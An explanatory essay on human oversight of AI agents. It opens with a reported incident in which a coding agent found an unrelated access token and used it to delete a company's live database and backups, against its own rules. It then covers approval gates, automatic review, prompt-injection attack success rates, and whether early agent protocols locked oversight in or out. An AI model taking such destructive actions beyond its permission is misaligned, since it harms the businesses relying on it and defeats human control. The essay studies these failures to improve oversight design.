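On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login credential failed to match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

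The agent needed permission to do this, so it searched for an access token, a code that lets software use an account, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete live data. Railway's system carried out the deletion in nine seconds without asking for confirmation, and also deleted the backups stored in the same volume.

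The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's clients, who had no record of the bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and quotes Crane announcing this on 27 April.

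The agent's instructions already prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. When Crane later asked the agent to explain its actions, it listed the rules it had broken. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the language model wrote it after the event. It does show that the agent had the rules and that nothing enforced them.

| Component | Would it have prevented the deletion? | Main weakness |
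|---|---|---|
| Approval gate in the coding tool | Possibly | The user might approve without reading, and the command identified the volume only by a code |
| Approval gate at Railway that only a person could answer | Probably | People who delete volumes often could get used to confirming |
| Token limited to the test environment or to web addresses | Yes, if the agent had no broader token | Somebody has to choose the right limits in advance |
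| 48-hour delay before deletion takes effect | No, but it would have been easy to undo | Somebody has to notice in time |
| Backups stored elsewhere | No | Restoring them takes time and may lose recent data |

Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the setup process did not make this choice obvious. The limits he lists restrict where a token works but not which operations it allows. If Crane needed to manage web addresses in the live environment, a token limited to that environment might still have been able to delete the live database.

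A token that could only manage web addresses would have been the most reliable protection, because it would have worked whether or not anyone was watching. An approval gate in Cursor would have been less reliable. Crane says in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) that he was at his computer at the time, so he could have answered an approval request. But he would have had to recognise that a deletion proposed during a test job would affect live data.

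Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its website, but deletions through the programming interface that the agent used took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to that interface and to the backups. It also says that it keeps separate backups at another site for disasters. If the 48-hour period had already covered the interface and the backups, Crane could have reversed the deletion that afternoon instead of waiting about three days.

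### Should people stop approving every action?

Many security practitioners now doubt that asking people to approve agents' actions works. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from the Black Hat security conference, points out that companies will soon run thousands of agents. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier approval rate of 93 per cent from Anthropic. These practitioners argue that if people approve almost everything, the prompts slow the work down and give a false sense of security. They would rather restrict what agents can reach, let software check each action, and involve a person only in unusual cases.

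Early results suggest that automatic review greatly reduces the number of requests. Cursor reports that only about 7 per cent of chats in its automatic review mode interrupt the user. There is also some evidence that automatic review stops attacks. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to plant malicious instructions in material that agents would read. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but an average of only 0.09 per cent succeeded against those models without it, so auto mode can explain little of that result.

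The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it still misses 11 per cent of dangerous commands. An agent that works unattended for hours can attempt many actions, and an attacker can keep trying until a dangerous command gets through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Mitchell and colleagues would also object to the conclusion that people are the weak part, because their research leads them to expect oversight to fail when people see a long series of similar requests, as the testers did. The testers' results don't show that people would do equally badly with two or three well-explained requests a day.

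The practitioners are convincing about routine commands, where human review adds little and automatic checks are clearly better. Their case is weaker for rare, irreversible actions such as deleting a company's database, because reviewing a single request takes little time and a mistake can do great damage. Nobody has yet published a comparable test of how well people review such requests when they receive only a few.

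### What a working gate would need

A hosting company that wants a person to approve every deletion of a live database should put the approval step in its own system, where it covers the website, the programming interface and any other route. An approval step in the customer's coding tool would miss an agent that used a different tool. The agent also must not be able to answer the approval request itself, so the company could send the request to the customer's phone.

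If nobody answers, the system should keep the database. Patriot shows why the default matters and why one default can't suit every system. A battery that waits for an answer may not survive a missile attack, so people have to use their judgment earlier, when they decide whether to switch to automatic mode. They also need to know exactly what each command does in that mode, which the officer who ordered the launchers to ready apparently did not.

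The request should state what will be deleted, based on the hosting company's records, not the agent's description. "Delete the live bookings database, last used 20 seconds ago" is much easier to judge than a volume number. The reviewer also needs enough time to check. ARI's *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* argues for a minimum review time in military systems, because good training and displays cannot help when the time available falls below a certain point. Delaying a database deletion by an hour would rarely matter.

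The reviewer also has to understand the system and be free to refuse. A colleague who maintains the database and has no deadline is a better choice than a developer who has promised to finish the job by five o'clock. If that colleague receives 200 requests a day, the company should first reduce the number, for example by letting agents delete test databases without approval.

Finally, the company has to test the gate with real reviewers in realistic conditions, which Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX lacked. The hosting company could occasionally slip a harmless fake request to delete something important in among the usual requests at a busy time. If reviewers refused 29 such requests out of 29, the company could be 95 per cent confident that they catch at least 90 per cent of errors of that kind.

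## Did early architectures bind later practice?

Railway could extend its 48-hour deletion delay without consulting anyone because it owned the whole system. A design that hundreds of companies share is harder to change. If an early standard had no approval message, later engineers might have declined to add one because too many products already depended on the standard.

### What would count as lock-in

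An old choice can survive because it still works well, or because a law requires it. To show lock-in, three conditions have to hold:

- a later document or product takes over the earlier choice and doesn't merely resemble it
- changing the choice would be costly
- no other cause explains its survival as well

Oversight is locked in if an early control survives because removing it would take too much work, and locked out if an early omission makes a control too hard to add. If designers can still add or remove the control with moderate effort, the early document did not bind later practice.

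A purchasing rule that requires bidders to use a standard is strong evidence for the first condition, as is a working implementation or a designer's own statement. A citation is weak evidence, since authors often cite work they don't use.

### The argument over a keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the QWERTY layout to around 1870, when its inventor was rearranging the keys to stop the type bars from jamming. By the mid-1890s manufacturers could build machines without this problem, but typists had learned to touch-type on QWERTY. Retraining them was expensive and changing the keys on a new machine was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

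David identified three causes. The parts of the system, here the keyboard and the typist's memory, had to match. Each new user made the layout more attractive to the next. And the investment in training was hard to reverse.

The economist Brian Arthur showed with a simple model how this process could lead to a worse result. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces his figures for two techniques, A and B, whose value to a new user depends on how many people already use them:

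| Earlier users of the technique | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first user chooses A because A is worth 10 and B is worth 4. This makes A slightly better for the second user, while B is still worth 4, so every later user also chooses A. The 91st user gets 19 but would have got 31 if everybody had chosen B.

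Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that somebody could profit by preventing this. If the values rise evenly between the figures in the table, B's owner could win over the first 20 users by paying them a total of about 63 units, then recover the money from later users. The owner would have to see that B will be better, and Arthur had assumed that nobody owned either technique.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis also separate situations that other economists had often treated as one. An early choice may last and do no harm, or it may turn out badly in a way nobody could have predicted. They count lock-in as a market failure only if people could have known about a better, affordable alternative and still failed to adopt it.

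They doubted that the keyboard met this standard. According to Puffert, they showed that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at no more than 2 to 6 per cent. Puffert adds that they did not address David's explanation of how typing lessons helped QWERTY win. He also thinks the lasting effects of an early choice matter even when nobody could have foreseen them. This matters for oversight because an operator without a stop command is in the same danger whether or not the committee could have foreseen the problem.

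### JAUS and the Army's robots

The descent of later standards from JAUS is well documented. SAE moved the original JAUS messages into its own standards. The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Interoperability Profile (IOP) Overarching Profile* (2011) then adopted SAE's messages "to the degree possible" for communication between the operator's console and the vehicle. SAE reaffirmed one of its standards, on sensing the environment, as recently as May 2026.

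The Army reinforced this choice by writing the profile into its contracts. Defense Daily's *Joint Office Defines Interoperability Standards For Unmanned Ground Systems* reported that all future requests for proposals would refer to the profile and that bidders would have to follow it. Mazzara's *Army Ground Robotics Interoperability Update* (2017) listed three programmes whose upcoming requests included it. According to *Just Released*, a notice from the industry consortium NAMC, the government has since released version 5.0.1 and invited companies to help write version 6.

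Replacing JAUS would probably be expensive because the robots, consoles and test software all use its messages, but there is no published estimate of the cost. The Army has considered alternatives. In 2017 one of its priorities was to decide whether JAUS was suitable for safety-critical control or whether J1939, a standard for heavy vehicles, would be better. It also planned a software bridge to ROS, a widely used set of robotics programs, that would make JAUS easier to combine with other designs.

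JAUS is neutral about whether a person or a program gives the orders, but the Army's profile sets requirements for an operator control unit. Version 0 covered functions that robots in the field already had, such as remote driving with cameras. The Army therefore started from machines that people steered, and the operator's console came more from existing practice than from JAUS.

In Mazzara's chart of the profile's development, versions after version 0 add handling of lost communications and a dead man's switch, which typically stops a machine when the operator lets go. The Army could also extend JAUS without replacing it. If JAUS lacked a message the Army needed, the Army could publish its own, propose it to SAE, and remove it from the profile once SAE had adopted it.

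The authority code is the best candidate for an inherited weakness. It does not identify the person in charge, and the Army's later handoff request still includes it. But the Army added a written explanation to the same request, so it could presumably have added an operator's name too.

Army ground robots are therefore probably locked into the message format, while oversight was left open. Liebowitz and Margolis would probably see little harm in keeping a format that can support new controls.

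### FIPA, JADE and today's agent protocols

FIPA influenced JADE, a free software platform for building agents, just as clearly. Bergenti, Caire and colleagues explain in *The First Twenty Years of Agent-Based Software Development with JADE* (2020) that Telecom Italia and the University of Parma started the project in 1998 because FIPA needed a working implementation to check its specifications. An EU-funded trial called Agentcities later connected FIPA-compliant platforms around the world, and more than 75 per cent of the active ones ran JADE. Developers often judged a product's compliance with FIPA by whether it worked with JADE.

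JADE also followed FIPA in having software supervise the agents. The program that hosts an agent manages the agent's changes of state from start to deletion. Telecom Italia built a system on JADE to manage part of its broadband network, including the lines to over 4 million modems. Replacing that system would presumably be costly, which may keep Telecom Italia on JADE but would not bind developers elsewhere.

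Few developers outside this community had reason to follow FIPA. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that FIPA's standards never spread widely on the open web, where simpler methods suited developers better. In Agentcities, even agents that complied with FIPA's standards needed extra agreements before they could work together. Bergenti and colleagues acknowledge that students find JADE difficult and that its reliance on Java limits its use in new projects. JADE's original team has stopped work on it, and its website now lists two contributors and invites others to join.

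Today's protocols resemble FIPA's in some ways. A FIPA agent could advertise its services in a directory, and an A2A agent describes what it can do in an "agent card", a file at a standard web address. Both have messages for requesting and refusing work. But engineers who need agents to find each other and exchange tasks could easily arrive at these features independently. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) attributes A2A to the need for a "common language" among agents built with different software, and FIPA set out to meet the same need.

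Some researchers think the resemblance shows that developers have forgotten FIPA. In a 2025 mailing-list exchange, Stefano Mariani complained that developers of agent protocols were "reinventing the wheel" and pointed them to FIPA's specifications. Marro (2025) replied that languages based on formal shared vocabularies do not suit modern agents, which communicate in ordinary language. If Mariani is right, the similarities are evidence against descent from FIPA, because developers arrived at similar designs independently.

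The one partial link between early architectures and later practice is IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP). *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) says that ACP draws on FIPA's message language, including its "propose", "accept" and "reject" messages. Petrova and colleagues report that ACP later merged into A2A. A2A already existed by then, so the merger can't explain A2A's original design.

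Petrova and colleagues also argue that MCP and A2A are a direct response to FIPA's complexity. If so, FIPA influenced them as an example of mistakes to avoid, but this is the survey's interpretation and not a statement by the protocols' designers. By contrast, *LDP* (2026), which proposes a newer agent protocol, says that it builds on A2A's pattern and mentions FIPA only as background. *Coral Protocol* (2025) states that the older agent languages "have not been the foundation" of language-model agents.

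FIPA and A2A differ most clearly on stopping agents, because A2A has no equivalent of the "destroy" command, FIPA's strongest control. If FIPA had bound A2A's designers, they would probably have kept such a command. FIPA therefore left oversight open for later protocols to decide.

### From the first language-model agents to commercial frameworks

There is less evidence that the 2023 agent designs shaped commercial products. *Exploring Large Language Model based Intelligent Agents*, a survey from January 2024, cites both Weng's outline and CoALA. This shows that researchers read them, but not that companies built products from them.

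Among current software, AG2 lets developers route an agent's question to a person. Most of the developer kits that Yao and colleagues examined have an approval option or a place to add one, though none requests approval by default. The omissions in the early outlines therefore did not make approval too hard to add.

AutoGPT made the opposite choice and asked for permission by default. That did not bind later developers either, since most of the hosts in the same sample do not ask by default. Anthropic's Claude Code did, but the company was not locked into that default and changed it for most new sessions in one release in August 2026.

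An approval that the server can verify is harder to add. If servers refused to act without a person's confirmation, they would refuse in most of the pairings of a risky tool with an application that Yao and colleagues examined, so a server developer who added this requirement alone would lose users. A host developer gains little from supporting confirmations that few servers require. These are the conditions David described, in which the two parts have to match and each side's best choice depends on what the other has already adopted.

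Arthur assumes that nobody owns the technique. That is also true of the missing approval record, so no company has an obvious reason to pay its early users. Kang and Diponegoro looked for "human escalation" in five agent protocols, including MCP and A2A, and found it in none. They counted a protocol only if it specifies when a decision must go to a person. A2A's "authorisation required" state does not qualify, because the agent decides whether to use it. They note that anyone could add escalation as an A2A extension, but that nobody had proposed one.

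Such an extension would probably take little technical work. Getting many companies to adopt it would be harder, and may become more so as A2A spreads. The Agentic AI Foundation counts 1,289 contributors to the project from 262 organisations. But Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported in August that A2A was moving to that foundation, which already hosts MCP. Having both protocols in one organisation should make it easier to agree on a common record.

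The early agent designs left open how humans would oversee agents. The protocols and the products built on them could still lock out verifiable approval. Liebowitz and Margolis would call that lock-out a market failure only if the benefits of a common approval record exceeded the cost of getting everyone to adopt it, and nobody has measured either.

### Abandoned standards and late additions

Several cases count against strong lock-in and show that later engineers may not depend on a published standard, even one with powerful backers. Nobody maintains the original JAUS reference architecture any more, because SAE's standards replaced it. FIPA dropped its specification on human-agent interaction within two years. NASA cancelled the project to build the robot that NASREM was intended for.

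Developers have also added oversight features late. According to Kang and Diponegoro, MCP gained elicitation, which lets a server question the user, in June 2025, seven months after the protocol's release. But adding a feature to a specification is much easier than making it effective. Yao and colleagues found tools that use elicitation before a destructive action, but most of them still run if the host can't relay the question.

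Some late additions are expensive even when one company controls the product. The US Congress exempted two 737 MAX models from its rule on crew-alerting systems, which suggests that changing a cockpit costs far more than adding a message to a protocol. Successful additions are also easier to find than abandoned ones, because a committee that rejects a control as too costly may leave no public record. The known cases therefore probably make late changes look easier than they are.

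### Law, liability, labour and capability

Related designs can require different oversight. Google published both A2A and AP2, but only AP2 requires proof of consent. Liability explains this difference better than their shared origin does, because disputed payments can cost merchants and card companies money.

Law best explains Europe's draft standard on human oversight, since the standard is meant to support Article 14. Policy also matters in the military case, where the Army could require an operator's console by contract even though JAUS did not.

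Labour cost probably explains much of the move away from having people approve every action. Anthropic reports that organisations using auto mode make more code changes, which gives companies a reason to drop manual approval, whatever design their agent came from. The same motive is much older than language models. In the 1990s, the Army wanted one supervisor to oversee up to six vehicles.

Rising capability has a similar effect and is hard to separate from labour cost. A more capable agent takes more actions in an hour, so approving them all takes more of a person's time. If it also makes fewer mistakes, each approval prevents less harm. Better software can also replace the reviewer, as Anthropic's classifier has in much of Claude Code's use.

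The AI Act will provide a clearer test in December 2027, when its rules for high-risk systems in the listed fields start to apply. If law is the stronger influence, companies that sell agents for recruitment or credit scoring in Europe should add the required controls, whichever framework they use. If some companies want to comply but can't because the tools and agents they connect to have no way to receive a person's decision, that would be good evidence that the protocols had prevented human oversight.
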